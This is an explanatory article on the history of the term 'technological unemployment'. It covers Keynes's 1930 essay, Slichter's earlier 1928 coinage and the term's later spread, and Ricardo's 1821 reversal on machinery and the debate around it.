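# Keynes and "technological unemployment": the 1930 definition, its origins and its spread

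## What Keynes wrote in 1930 and how he defined the term

Technological unemployment is joblessness that arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) defined the term this way in one sentence of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), a short essay about how rich the world might be a century later. He discussed unemployment to explain why a time of fast progress felt like a time of decline. Writers often credit him with coining the phrase, but it was in print in the United States by February 1928.

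### The essay and its occasion

Keynes first gave the essay as a talk in 1928 to several small societies, among them the Essay Society of Winchester College and the Political Economy Club at Cambridge, according to the headnote in his *Collected Writings*. Two years later the Anglo-Spanish Friendship Society invited him to Madrid. Sellarès (2020), in *Keynes en Madrid y la "delightful people"*, reconstructs the visit from letters, drafts and newspapers. Keynes asked the British ambassador whether a "fanciful" paper would suit the audience better than a technical one. The ambassador said yes, and Keynes developed his old notes. He spoke on 10 June 1930 at the Residencia de Estudiantes, a student residence modelled on the Oxford and Cambridge colleges. *The Nation and Athenaeum* printed the essay in two parts, on 11 and 18 October 1930. Keynes reprinted it the next year in his collection *Essays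 in Persuasion*, where it takes up sixteen pages.

It is hard to say how much of the essay dates from 1928. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, point out that only one version reached print, so it is unclear whether the American crash of 1929 and the slump changed Keynes's ideas. Sellarès finds that the Madrid lecture was the same in essence as the printed text. Some of the wording must be later than the first talks, since Keynes cites British output for 1929 and mentions "the prevailing world depression". The printed text alone doesn't show whether he also wrote the sentence on technological unemployment after those talks.

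Unemployment in Britain had by then been high for a decade. Paker (2020), in *Industrial, regional, and gender divides in British unemployment between the wars*, describes how the collapse of the boom after the First World War pushed the unemployment rate above 20 per cent. Other countries recovered during the 1920s, while the British rate stayed near 10 per cent until the slump of the early 1930s put another two million people out of work.

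Keynes opened with the economic pessimism of the time. People were saying that the great growth of the nineteenth century was over and that Britain should expect decline. Keynes thought they had mistaken "growing-pains" for "the rheumatics of old age". He also described two political forms of pessimism and predicted that events would prove both wrong. Revolutionaries believed that things were so bad that only violent change could help, while reactionaries believed that economic and social life was too precariously balanced to risk any experiment. In reply to all of them, he wrote that British industry had produced more in 1929 than ever before. He estimated that the waste and confusion of the moment cost at most 7½ per cent of the national income, and that what remained was as much as the whole would have been five or six years earlier.

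### The definition

Near the end of the essay's first part, Keynes writes that "we are being afflicted with a new disease", technological unemployment, whose name some readers may not have heard. He defines it as unemployment due to "our discovery of means of economising the use of labour ...". Elsewhere in the essay he calls finding new uses "labour absorption", meaning the re-employment of workers whose old jobs are no longer needed.

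The important word in the definition is "outrunning". Saving labour causes technological unemployment in this sense only when it happens faster than the economy finds new work. Even an economy that sheds labour slowly can have a good deal of it if new work comes more slowly still. Technological unemployment can therefore grow either because invention speeds up or because new jobs appear more slowly. Keynes himself blamed invention, writing that "the very rapidity of these changes" was causing the harm.

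Keynes named no particular machine or trade, so a better way of organising a shift would count as a means of economising labour, as would a new loom. This breadth suited the period. *The new industrial revolution and wages*, an American book of the time, attributes the rise in factory output per worker to better management, less waste and more efficient workers as well as to machinery. According to Küsters and Schneider, the economist Joseph Schumpeter later thought the usual formula, the displacement of workmen by machinery, too narrow. In 1939 he extended the term to organisational change and to people who lose their jobs because a rival industry has improved its methods, such as cotton pickers when other fibres take cotton's market. Keynes's sentence plainly covers reorganisation. It is less clear that it covers the cotton pickers, because they lose their jobs when buyers switch to other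 fibres, not because cotton can be picked with fewer workers.

The definition also describes Keynes's own time. Küsters and Schneider found several economists who misread it as a prediction of future joblessness, an easy mistake to make because the essay's title refers to a time two generations ahead. In that passage, Keynes predicted only that readers would "hear a great deal" of the term in later years. In the next sentence he adds that technological unemployment was only "a temporary phase of maladjustment", a separate claim that one can reject while accepting the definition.

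### How fast labour-saving was going

Keynes believed that technique in manufacture and transport had improved faster in the previous ten years than ever before. His main evidence was that American factory output per head was 40 per cent greater in 1925 than in 1919, which is compound growth of almost 6 per cent a year. *The new industrial revolution and wages* gives the same 40 per cent figure. He thought "temporary obstacles" were holding Europe back, and claimed only that technical efficiency there was growing by more than 1 per cent a year. He suspected that agriculture would be next. He thought that within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacture might need only "a quarter of the human effort" that people were used to.

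That forecast depends heavily on the American figure. Doing the same work with a quarter of the effort requires a fourfold rise in output per unit of effort. This takes about 25 years at the American pace of 1919 to 1925, but almost 140 at 1 per cent a year, the lower limit Keynes set for Europe.

Six years is a short period to project from, and these six followed a bad decade for productivity. According to *The Stock Market Crash—And After*, another American book of the period, output per factory worker rose very little between 1899 and 1909, fell between 1909 and 1919, and then rose 53.5 per cent between 1919 and 1927. Some of that rise may have been recovery from the war years. The speed-up was real and sudden, which helps explain why people wanted a name for its effects, but nobody could tell from the figures available in 1930 whether it would last.

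A larger gap in the evidence is that Keynes's definition compares two speeds and he measured only one. He gives figures for labour-saving, but none for the rate at which displaced workers were finding new jobs, and no count of those who had failed to. American factories employed 2.9 per cent fewer wage-earners in 1927 than in 1919, according to *The Stock Market Crash—And After*, but we cannot tell from this whether the people who left were idle or had gone to work in shops, garages and offices. Schumpeter, looking back on the United States of the 1920s, judged that the system as a whole had absorbed much more technological unemployment than it had created. If he was right, the country that supplied the best figure for labour-saving did not, as a whole, have the problem Keynes described.

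Britain is an awkward case for a different reason. Workers' slow movement into new jobs was certainly part of the British trouble, but it is much more doubtful that labour-saving methods had displaced them in the first place. Paker finds that unemployment in the 1920s was higher in industries that had expanded for the war and in those that exported much of their output. Many of the jobless men came from coal mining, shipbuilding, and iron and steel founding, and many of the jobless women from cotton textiles. These industries had to adjust to disrupted world trade. In 1925 Britain returned to the gold standard at $4.86 to the pound, a rate Keynes had opposed, which made British exports even more expensive.

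### Two speeds: an invented example

Under Keynes's definition, technological unemployment can grow even while new uses for labour absorb most of the displaced workers. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, all employed at the start, labour-saving methods free four workers each year and new uses for labour take on three. After five years, the methods have freed 20 workers and the new uses have absorbed 15, so five are idle.

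If the economy now frees four workers each year and takes on four, labour-saving no longer exceeds absorption, but five workers are still unemployed. That number stays the same for as long as the two rates are equal, because it changes each year only by the difference between them. Unemployment falls only when the economy takes on workers faster than it frees them. If it freed three workers a year and took on four, unemployment would take five years to return to zero.

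The other way to employ the five idle workers is to shorten everyone's hours. Ninety-five workers at 48 hours a week supply 4,560 hours of labour, the same as a hundred workers at 45.6 hours. Cutting everyone's week by 5 per cent would therefore make room for the five without any new use for labour, provided that the work divides up neatly, the idle can do it, and output per hour holds steady. Each worker's weekly pay would also fall by 5 per cent unless hourly pay rose. Keynes had both routes in mind, since he envisaged a fifteen-hour working week in his essay.

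If invention slowed only to the pace at which the economy absorbs displaced workers, the number of unemployed workers would stop growing but would not fall, so technological unemployment would persist.

### Technological and cyclical unemployment

In October 1930 most newly idle workers had lost their jobs because of a general fall in business activity. This more familiar kind of unemployment is called cyclical, and Keynes explained it two months after the essay in *The Great Slump of 1930* (1930), which the *Nation and Athenaeum* published on 20 and 27 December. He wrote that ten million workers stood idle in the United States, Britain and Germany. His explanation, which does not involve machines, was that prices had fallen further than costs, so firms laid people off because they could not expect to sell the goods without a loss.

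Keynes attributed this to a shortage of investment. Firms pay out incomes for making both consumption goods and capital goods, such as plant and buildings. If the public saves a larger share of its income than the share of production that goes into capital goods, the makers of consumption goods take in less than they have paid out, and they cut back. Lenders were asking more for loans than new enterprise could afford, falling prices had frightened borrowers, and new investment in the United States was probably 20 to 30 per cent lower than in 1928. Keynes compared the situation to "magneto trouble", a fault in the ignition of a car that is otherwise sound. The world's resources and techniques were "just as fertile and productive as they were". He proposed that the central banks of the main creditor countries act together to revive lending and enterprise.

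A rough way to tell technological unemployment from unemployment caused by a slump is to look at what happens when sales recover. A worker laid off in a slump can expect to be called back to the same job, because the firm still needs it done whenever it has customers. A worker whose task the firm has learned to do without won't be called back, however good trade becomes, and has to wait for someone to find a new use for labour. Keynes distinguished the two in the October essay. He said the depression was hiding from people "what is going on under the surface", which included technological unemployment.

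In practice the layers overlap. New uses for labour mostly come from new enterprise, which Keynes found lacking in December. If labour-saving continues at its old pace while investment collapses, absorption falls behind, and the resulting unemployment strictly fits the definition of technological unemployment, even though a slump caused it. Some of this overlap is already in the October essay, where Keynes complains of slow labour absorption and, in the same sentence, blames the world's banking system for keeping interest rates too high.

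Other economists saw the connection and drew different conclusions from it, as Küsters and Schneider show. Alvin Hansen argued in 1932 that booms supply the new jobs for displaced workers, so abolishing the business cycle would make technological unemployment worse. Schumpeter even wrote that "cyclical unemployment is technological unemployment", since in his theory innovation drives the cycle. Paker's figures for Britain give some support to the idea that the two kinds of unemployment are linked, because workers moved from declining to growing industries particularly fast during the Depression itself. Keynes's distinction still holds as one between causes, but it is much harder to use it to classify individual unemployed people.

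### How long, and counted for whom

In his definition, Keynes did not specify whether a month without work is enough or the job must be gone for good. Nor did he say whose unemployment he meant. His "we" suggests a whole society, but the definition can also apply to a single weaver or to all weavers, and the result may differ between them. Küsters and Schneider point out that the same finding, such as a loss of jobs in an occupation after a new technique came in, can count for or against technological unemployment depending on the scale a writer has in mind.

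The invented economy has the same ambiguity. Once four workers lose their jobs and four find new ones each year, five are always idle, and the unemployment rate stays at 5 per cent no matter who is hired. If employers hire whoever has waited longest, each spell out of work lasts about fifteen months and everyone finds work again. If they prefer the newly displaced, whose skills are fresh, the original five never work again.

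Later economists did little to clarify the term. Küsters and Schneider read 133 articles from leading economics journals that use it and found that 85 gave no definition, 95 gave no indication of how long the unemployment might last, and 67 gave none of its scale. They propose that writers specify both duration and scale. For example, "permanent aggregate" technological unemployment occurs when the whole economy's demand for labour falls and does not recover, and "impermanent occupational" technological unemployment occurs when the members of one trade lose their work and later find other jobs or leave the labour force. In those terms, Keynes was describing impermanent and probably aggregate unemployment. He indicates that it is impermanent in the sentence after his definition, but "aggregate" is a guess based on his pronouns.

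## Who used the term first and how it spread

The earliest known use of "technological unemployment" in print is in an article by the American economist Sumner Slichter in the weekly *The New Republic* on 8 February 1928, more than two and a half years before Keynes's essay appeared. Gregory Woirol, who wrote a history of the American debate, concluded in 2006 that the term "apparently first appeared" there, and Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides repeat his finding in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (2010). Küsters and Schneider think that Slichter "probably" coined it. An older example could still turn up in a newspaper or a union journal.

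### Slichter's article

Slichter (1892–1959) was then a labour economist at Cornell University. His article, "The Price of Industrial Progress", started from government figures that showed large falls in employment in American factories and on the railways. He gave "two principal causes, one cyclical and the other technological", and thought the cyclical one less important. He argued that technical change had put people out of work before, but that the violent swings of the business cycle had hidden it. He believed that business cycles were now under better control, so this unemployment had become visible, and "the problem of 'technological' unemployment will be with us permanently". He considered lower wages, lower prices and easier credit as ways of creating jobs, but found them all unsatisfactory.

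Slichter's confidence about the business cycle looked badly misplaced within two years. His "permanently" is harder to judge, because it could mean that the same people never work again or that machines keep displacing new people while the earlier ones find jobs. On either reading he was more pessimistic than Keynes, who used "technological unemployment" to describe a temporary phase.

The magazine's editors took Slichter's side in the same issue, in an editorial that *The new industrial revolution and wages* reprints in part. They wrote that economists had long lectured workers for opposing machinery, and that the unions had recently begun to accept it. The editors doubted that this would last if millions of workers lost their jobs for other people's gain in a "short run" that might go on for years. The reprinted passage describes the problem at some length without using Slichter's phrase,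 so it was probably not yet a stock expression even at his own magazine.

Slichter soon dropped the argument. Katselidis and colleagues show that by 1929 he was writing in the *American Economic Review* that unemployment was "primarily a price phenomenon", and that people who blamed technical progress overlooked this. But in 1932 he treated labour-saving inventions as the fundamental cause. Katselidis and colleagues describe this as a shift that the Depression may have caused, but given the February 1928 article, it looks more like a return to his first opinion.

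### What prompted the name

New statistics had made the subject urgent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics began a study of productivity in the early 1920s, dropped it in 1924 for lack of money and qualified staff, and resumed it in 1926 because the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, had announced that it would tie its wage demands to productivity. According to Katselidis and colleagues, four major sets of figures came out between May and July 1927: two from the Bureau, a census monograph on manufacturing, and one from the Department of Commerce that also covered farming, mining and the railways. They showed that in some industries output per worker had risen while employment had fallen.

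That year the Secretary of Labor, James Davis, gave a speech on "The Problem of the Worker Displaced by Machinery". *Automation and Job Loss*, a post on the Conversable Economist blog, reprints long extracts. Davis, a former ironworker, described a bottle-making machine that produced 41 times as much per worker as the old hand methods, and a sheet-steel rolling process he had seen the week before that had six times the capacity of the old one. In the long run, he said, new industries had always absorbed displaced workers, but now the country was developing machinery "at a faster rate than we have been developing new industries". Keynes later used the same comparison of speeds in his definition. Davis also expected the trouble to pass, and spoke of a "period of adjustment". Keynes may have reached the idea without knowing of the speech, but it was not new in 1930.

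In *Victims of the Machine* (October 1927), The New Republic's editors tried to work out where former factory workers had gone. They put factory employment about 10 per cent below its 1919 level, while *The Stock Market Crash—And After* put the fall at only 2.9 per cent, so even the basic figure was uncertain. The railways and mines were also shedding jobs, the farm population was shrinking, and the editors did not believe that shops and sales offices had taken on everyone else. They concluded that nobody knew where the workers had gone, because the United States had no reliable count of the unemployed.

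The editors had no short name for what they were describing. Older expressions were clumsy. When Congress authorised a study of the subject in 1894, it used the phrase "the effect of the use of machinery upon labor". Slichter's two-word term was much easier to use, and it appeared when newspapers were looking for one. On 26 February 1928, eighteen days after his article, *The New York Times* ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands".

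By later estimates, unemployment was low at the time. The Conversable Economist post gives 3.9 per cent for 1927, and History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History* gives 4.2 per cent at the time of the *Times* headline and calls the newspaper's claim overstated. Ciafone, in *The Industrial Scrap Heap*, draws on economic historians who think the low rate hid considerable hardship, since manufacturers were pushing workers out and the growing service industries were slow to take them in. Both can be true, because a few groups can be out of work for long periods while the national rate stays low. The phrase caught on before the Depression, while most Americans who wanted work had it.

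### From *The New Republic* to Keynes, 1928 to 1930

Slichter used the phrase again in the title of an unpublished paper for the American Economic Association's 1928 meeting. By then it had spread to the labour press. *Man vs. Machine* (Ebert, 1928), published that November in the left-wing monthly *Labor Age*, attacked the growing use of cigarette-vending machines. One chain of stores had ordered more than 50,000 of these "mechanical men", and Justus Ebert didn't believe their maker's claim that they would supplement shop assistants, not replace them. He wrote that technological unemployment "has been invented as the phrase best expressing the new conditions". He named no inventor, but his remark shows that a writer who followed labour affairs closely regarded the expression as new in 1928.

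People with very different aims then adopted the term. Ciafone finds that unions, campaigners for old-age pensions, members of Congress, industrialists and efficiency experts all used it. The pension campaigners had argued for years that employers threw older workers on the "industrial scrap heap". If machines were making older people unemployable, the campaigners could present a pension as something industry owed those workers. Ciafone argues that the phrase helped to win Social Security, the federal pension system of the 1930s, because people who agreed on little else accepted it.

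The term gained official recognition when the Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929) reported on the American economy since 1922. Herbert Hoover, by then president, had chaired the committee. It wrote of "what has come to be known as 'technological' unemployment", traced it to new machinery and processes, and asked for continuing attention to this "newer problem". The committee thought the hardship temporary and the social gain permanent, and it credited the growth of "mass services", such as travel, entertainment and hotels, with preventing a critical unemployment problem. Time magazine summed up the report as, almost, "1929 and All's Well".

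Some modern accounts date the term too late. The book chapter *Technological unemployment* (2019) places the term's origin in the 1930s, but also lists the committee's report, which predates the 1930s, among the first documents to use it. Küsters and Schneider write that they found no use in economics journals before the 1930s, but their own appendix quotes a journal sentence from 1929 in which an economist, writing before Keynes's essay appeared, dismisses "the notion, however fallacious, of technological unemployment".

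In Britain the usual word was "rationalisation", which meant reorganising industry to produce more with less labour. T. E. Gregory, a professor of banking at the University of London, spoke on it to the British Association in September 1930, as The Spectator's *Rationalization at the British Association* (1930) records. His article "Rationalisation and Technological Unemployment" appeared in that year's *Economic Journal*. American officials were still somewhat cautious about the newer term. In May 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931) had a part on "technological unemployment", with the phrase in quotation marks.

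Keynes did not claim to have coined "technological unemployment". In the text that the Economics Network reprints, he wrote that "some readers" might not have heard the name, which implies that it was already in circulation and that others would recognise it.

It is less clear when Keynes picked up the term. According to Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, he revised the essay for two years after the first talk, and no printed evidence shows that the 1928 talks contained the phrase. Küsters and Schneider write only that Slichter's article "may" predate Keynes's first use. An American source seems likely, since Keynes's best figure for labour-saving came from the same kind of American productivity statistics that had set off the debate in the United States. That is a guess, and he could equally have heard the phrase in conversation.

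### The Depression and after

The phrase became common during the Depression, as people tried to explain why millions were unemployed. Economists disagreed about how long the effects of machinery could last. Katselidis and colleagues place Paul Douglas and Gottfried Haberler among those who expected the market to reabsorb displaced workers, and Slichter, Emil Lederer, Rexford Tugwell and Alvin Hansen among those who feared that rigid prices and wages would prevent it. After 1933 the theoretical argument faded and economists turned to measurement, but poor data held them back. In a study of mechanisation, for instance, the NBER, a private research organisation, asked what the employment histories of individual workers could show about whether machines caused at least temporary unemployment.

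Schumpeter's examples for his wider definition of 1939 included coachmen who lost their work to the motor car and bookkeepers who lost theirs to calculating machines. He said the narrower definition he was replacing had long been in use, although the term was only eleven years old. His definition covers nearly all job losses, and he admitted that, except in the very short run, no unemployment was purely technological. He was also inconsistent about how long it lasted, calling it "ephemeral" in one passage, at least for the individual, but conceding in another that for many workers a loss that looks temporary in the statistics is often permanent, and that the new job, when it comes, may be less skilled or insecure.

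Theorists returned to the subject in the 1940s. Hans Neisser, who published an article on "permanent" technological unemployment in 1942, complained that people kept answering a theoretical question with historical facts. In a passage that EconoSpeak's *Hans P. Neisser* (2014) reprints, he compared this to denying the law of gravity because we see so few people falling towards the centre of the earth. He meant that other forces may have created jobs while machines destroyed them, so a record of high employment cannot by itself show that machines do no lasting harm. The objection is sound, but by the same reasoning, mass unemployment in a slump does not show that machines are to blame.

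Interest then declined. Küsters and Schneider suggest that economists had exhausted the data and methods of the time. The economy had also changed, and by 1941 an economist could present American rearmament as a way out of technological unemployment. Paul Samuelson discussed the term in the second chapter of his famous 1948 textbook. Küsters and Schneider examined 43 economics textbooks from 2004 to 2014 and did not find the term in any of them, though about a third discuss technology displacing workers, usually in a few lines and often under the heading of structural unemployment.

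Fear of machines returned in the 1960s. The Conversable Economist post describes a 1961 news story about the "automation jobless" and a national commission on technology and automation, which President Kennedy advocated and President Johnson signed into law. Unemployment was 3.8 per cent when the commission reported in February 1966. In economics journals, "technological unemployment" became a little more common again, but much of the argument was now about "automation" and "structural" unemployment.

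The third revival began after 2010. Robert Skidelsky (2012), in *Labour's Paradise Lost*, returned to Keynes's essay after the financial crisis to ask how rich countries would regain full employment, and introduced the phrase as Keynes's own. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken it up. Daniel Susskind (2026), in *Work, Out of Reach*, a lecture at Gresham College, divides technological unemployment into a "structural" kind, in which there are too few jobs, and a "frictional" kind, in which jobs exist but people lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place, or would rather stay idle than take work that conflicts with their identity. He expects the frictional kind to matter more for now. Unlike the disappearance of jobs that Slichter described in 1928, frictional unemployment can occur even when there are enough jobs for everyone.

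### What economists have meant by it

The study by Küsters and Schneider provides the fullest evidence on how economists have used the term. They searched the full text of twelve leading economics journals, ten general and two specialised, as far back as each one goes, and found 153 articles containing the phrase. They removed 20 that were not research articles or had the phrase only in a reference, then classified the remaining 133 by hand.

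| What the article states or implies | Number of articles (of 133) |
|---|---|
| Technological unemployment is possible | 97 |
| It is impossible | 4 |
| Nothing about whether it is possible | 32 |
| It is only impermanent | 30 |
| It is only permanent | 3 |
| It can be either | 5 |
| Nothing about how long it lasts | 95 |

Articles that state or imply that technological unemployment is possible outnumber those that reject the idea by 97 to 4. Economists are supposed to have argued over this for two centuries, and Küsters and Schneider are surprised by the apparent agreement. They warn that it may rest on a misunderstanding, since most of the articles never define the term. An author who means a few months between jobs and one who means a lasting fall in the demand for labour would both count among the 97. In addition, 76 of the 133 articles mention the phrase only in passing. The search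 may also have missed economists who avoid the expression because they think the whole idea is confused.

Only 36 of the articles state or imply that technological unemployment has ever happened, and 26 of those give an example. The most common example is the United States in the 1920s or 1930s, which appears more often than the early Industrial Revolution in Britain. In articles published since 1980, the phrase tends to appear near the beginning, where authors explain why their subject matters, and less often in the middle, where they would have to define or measure technological unemployment. Küsters and Schneider infer from this that economists use the term to connect their work with a public worry. This use helps explain how the term has lasted almost a century without an agreed meaning.

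### Why Keynes gets the credit

Slichter published his article in a political weekly, but economists tracing a technical term's origin mostly search books and scholarly journals. His conference paper, which might have corrected the record, was never published. By 1929 he was arguing against his own explanation, so he had little reason to defend his claim to the phrase. Küsters and Schneider therefore find the attribution to Keynes understandable. Keynes was also much more famous, reprinted his essay in a book that stayed in use, and defined the term in a single, easily quoted sentence. Susskind is among the many who write that Keynes "coins the term".

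Reading Keynes as a forecaster of mass joblessness is a more serious error, because it changes his argument. Susskind comes close to it when he asks why we might fail to find new uses for human labour in the future, "as Keynes worried". Keynes's worry about finding new uses for labour was about 1930. He forecast that a century later people would be rich enough to need very little work, and he worried about how they would fill their time.

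People work less in both cases, and the difference is whether they want more work. Küsters and Schneider separate the two cases using the International Labour Organization's definition, which counts only people who are looking for a job as unemployed. A weaver who is looking for work after the mill has closed is therefore unemployed, while someone in Keynes's imagined future who is content to work three hours a day is not.

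## Ricardo and the earlier argument over machinery

Economists argued about whether machines put people out of work long before they had a short name for the problem. Ishii's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018) dates the discussion to the seventeenth century. In the first half of the nineteenth century, it grew into a major dispute that historians call the machinery question. Both main positions in the American debate of the 1920s were in print by 1821.

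### Say's case that the harm passes

Jean-Baptiste Say's *A Treatise on Political Economy*, first published in French in 1803, contains an early form of compensation theory, the view that machines create enough new work to replace the jobs they remove. Say (1767–1832) had worked in the cotton industry and thought machines could do harm. When a city lays water pipes, its water-carriers lose income, and he thought workers without a living suffered far more than a capitalist whose money lies idle.

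He expected three things to reduce the distress. First, machines take time to build and longer to spread, so workers can prepare and the government can act. In a footnote that Küsters and Schneider point out, he suggested public works such as canals, roads and churches. Second, building the machines takes labour, and the water pipes would need carpenters, masons and smiths. Third, displaced workers are also consumers, and gain when the product becomes cheaper.

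Say's long-run argument relied mainly on demand. A lower price attracts more buyers, and the trade may end up with more workers than before. He reckoned that one printer did the work of 200 copyists, so printing must at first have put 199 of every 200 copyists out of work. Soon, he wrote, there were more printers than there had ever been copyists. Counting type-founders, paper-makers, bookbinders and booksellers, he thought the book trade probably employed a hundred times as many people as before. That figure is a guess, and even if it is right, it does not show what became of the copyists.

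Say also thought it useless to ban machines. In 1789 hand spinners in Normandy destroyed the new spinning-jennies. He argued that if they had kept the machines out, customers would have bought foreign cotton, and the spinners would not have got the factory jobs that most of them eventually found.

His argument depends on the assumption, which he states only in passing, that a new machine does not reduce the amount produced. He wrote that "if it did, it would be absurd to adopt it". Ricardo came to believe that an owner could have good reason to adopt a machine that reduced output.

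### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo (1772–1823), one of the founders of modern economics, at first held much the same view as Say. He later explained his old opinion in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* with an example about stockings. If a machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, the stocking trade would discharge some of its workers. The capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owners would want to use it, so they would hire the same amount of labour to make something else.

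In February 1819 Ricardo entered the House of Commons as member for Portarlington, a seat with about twelve electors. He probably never saw them, according to Cannan's *Ricardo in Parliament*. On 16 December the House debated a plan by the reformer Robert Owen to employ the poor in communities that farmed with spades. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Ricardo said that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". He still defended this opinion in a letter of March 1820.

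Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles* in 1821, and said in it that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change". He now thought that replacing labour with machinery was often very harmful to workers, and that their belief that it hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

Ricardo's reversal dismayed the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch, who had just published a fuller version of compensation theory than Say's. McCulloch argued that if cotton became cheaper and people did not buy more of it, they would spend the savings on other goods, whose makers would need more workers. In June 1821, Ishii recounts, he wrote to Ricardo that nothing could damage economics more than seeing its most eminent figure defend one set of opinions one day and surrender them the next.

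### The £20,000 example

Ricardo's argument depends on the distinction between fixed and circulating capital. Fixed capital is what the owner holds in buildings and machines. Circulating capital is what the owner spends on supporting workers, and it has to be available before they have produced anything.

Ricardo imagines a capitalist who both farms and manufactures necessities. The capitalist has £20,000 of capital, £7,000 of it fixed and £13,000 circulating, and earns 10 per cent a year. In an ordinary year he pays his workers £13,000 in wages. They spend it on his stock of food and necessities, and produce a new stock worth £15,000. He keeps £2,000 as profit, which leaves £13,000 to begin the next year.

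One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine. All the workers receive their usual wages, but only half produce necessities.

| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| New machine | none | £7,500 | none |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
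| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

After the building year the capitalist has £7,000 in old fixed capital, £7,500 in the machine and £5,500 in necessities, which again makes £20,000. But £7,500 that used to support labour is now in equipment. If each worker costs £100 a year (a figure that Ricardo does not give), the capitalist employed 130 people before and can now employ only 55.

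In Ricardo's example, nobody loses a job while workers are building the machine. Job losses begin the following year, when the smaller stock of necessities has to last until the next one is ready. Küsters and Schneider instead summarise Ricardo as expecting unemployment at least for as long as owners are diverting capital into building machinery.

The owner's profit stays at £2,000 in every column because it is ten per cent of the whole £20,000 capital, however many people that capital employs. The remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year, after repairs, to replace the £5,500 spent on wages and pay that profit. Ricardo calls the owner's share the net produce and the total the gross produce. He wrote that his mistake had been to suppose that the two always rose together. The owner cares about the net produce, but the number of people a country can employ depends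 on the gross produce.

These figures measure the value of goods, but people's living standards depend on the quantity they can buy. If the machine makes goods much cheaper, £7,500 may buy more of them than before. Ricardo accepted this, and wrote that there need be no surplus of workers if output grew so much that the net produce alone contained as much food and necessities as the whole gross produce had. He claimed only that machinery may reduce the gross produce, and that workers suffer when it does.

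### The limits he set

Hollander (2019), in *Retrospectives*, observes that Ricardo seems to take both sides of the question even within this one chapter. Towards the end, Ricardo explains that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear. Real inventions, he says, come gradually and mostly affect how owners use new savings, so they seldom pull capital out of its existing employment. He expected the demand for labour to keep growing with capital, but more slowly, because a rising share of capital would go into machines.

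He also thought that saving would repair the damage. Cheaper goods would let owners live as well as before on less money, and they could use the difference to hire people. He expected these savings "soon" to exceed what the country had lost. In his example, how soon depends on how much the capitalist saves. At 10 per cent profit, it would take four years to rebuild the missing £7,500 if all the profits went into wages, but thirteen years if only a quarter did. It would take longer still if some of the savings went into more machines.

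Ricardo opposed restricting machinery. He argued that if a country discouraged it, owners would take their capital abroad, where it would employ nobody at home, while even a heavily mechanised business needs some workers. He repeated this position in the Commons on 30 May 1823, when hand-weavers from Stockport petitioned for a minimum wage and complained of machines. According to Hansard, he told the House that machinery could harm "the working classes generally", not just the people in one trade, but that he would not tolerate any law against it. He advised the workers to show more "forethought", so that fewer of them would compete for work.

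### What changed his mind

Ricardo changed his mind between his letter of March 1820 and the new edition a little over a year later. Historians disagree about why.

John Barton argued in an 1817 pamphlet that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. He also wrote to Ricardo, who rejected the argument in May of that year. For this reason Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, doubt that Barton persuaded him, and think the misery of the hand-loom weavers is more likely to have done so. By their figures, a weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. In 1819 Ricardo joined the parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws, which dealt with relief for the destitute, so he must have heard a great deal of evidence about low wages.

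The timing does not fit this very well. The weavers' protests peaked in 1818 and 1819, and Ricardo was still defending machinery at the end of that period. The Commons did return to the subject in June 1820, when, according to Hansard, a member asked for a committee on the power loom and complained that it was free of the taxes weavers paid on necessities. But power looms can hardly have caused most of the fall in earnings. Acemoglu and Johnson count only 14,150 of them in 1820, compared with 240,000 hand-loom weavers, and newcomers could easily take up weaving.

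Hollander, whom Küsters and Schneider quote, suggests that Ricardo may have picked up the idea, perhaps unconsciously, from his friend Thomas Malthus's *Principles* (1820). But Malthus feared that a country could produce more than people would buy, while Ricardo's example is about a country that produces less. Ricardo insisted on this difference when McCulloch accused him of adopting Malthus's views.

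The evidence is strongest for Barton's influence. Küsters and Schneider report that Ricardo's biographers, Henderson and Davis, find that by April 1821 he had privately acknowledged that Barton led him to revise his views. They also suggest that the weavers' protests may have prompted him to return to arguments he had dismissed. This would explain both the delay and the contents of the chapter, which discusses fixed and circulating capital at length without mentioning hand-loom weavers.

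### Would lower wages bring the workers back?

McCulloch's main objection was that competition rules out a fall in output. He reasoned that manufacturers install machines only to make cotton cloth more cheaply, but its price would rise if they made less of it, so Ricardo must be describing a monopoly. He added that nobody would invest in a machine to earn the same £2,000 as before. That is a fair criticism of the figures, although Ricardo had explained elsewhere in the chapter that the first user of a machine makes large profits until competitors catch up. Ricardo had already replied to the argument about cloth by saying that demand for it would fall too, because workers without wages cannot buy it and farmers who used to grow their food have less to exchange for it.

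In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior cited figures showing that British consumption of domestically produced cotton cloth rose from an average of 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28, while the power loom was spreading. The figures cover only one booming trade, so they don't show what happened to the output of the whole country, but they count against Ricardo's belief that machinery "frequently" reduces output.

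The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made a more searching objection. He argued that displaced workers compete for jobs and wages fall, so other employers find it worthwhile to hire them, or to keep using methods that need more workers, until everyone has work again. Wicksell agreed that machines could lower wages, but not that they could lower total output. Ricardo had used a similar argument in March 1820, when he told McCulloch that if one man put up a steam engine and wages then fell, it would not pay anyone else to do the same. Wicksell sent a paper on the subject to *The Economic Journal* in 1924, but Keynes, its editor, rejected it. *Introduction to "Ricardo on Machinery and the present Unemployment"* (Jonung, 1981) presented it to the journal's readers more than half a century later.

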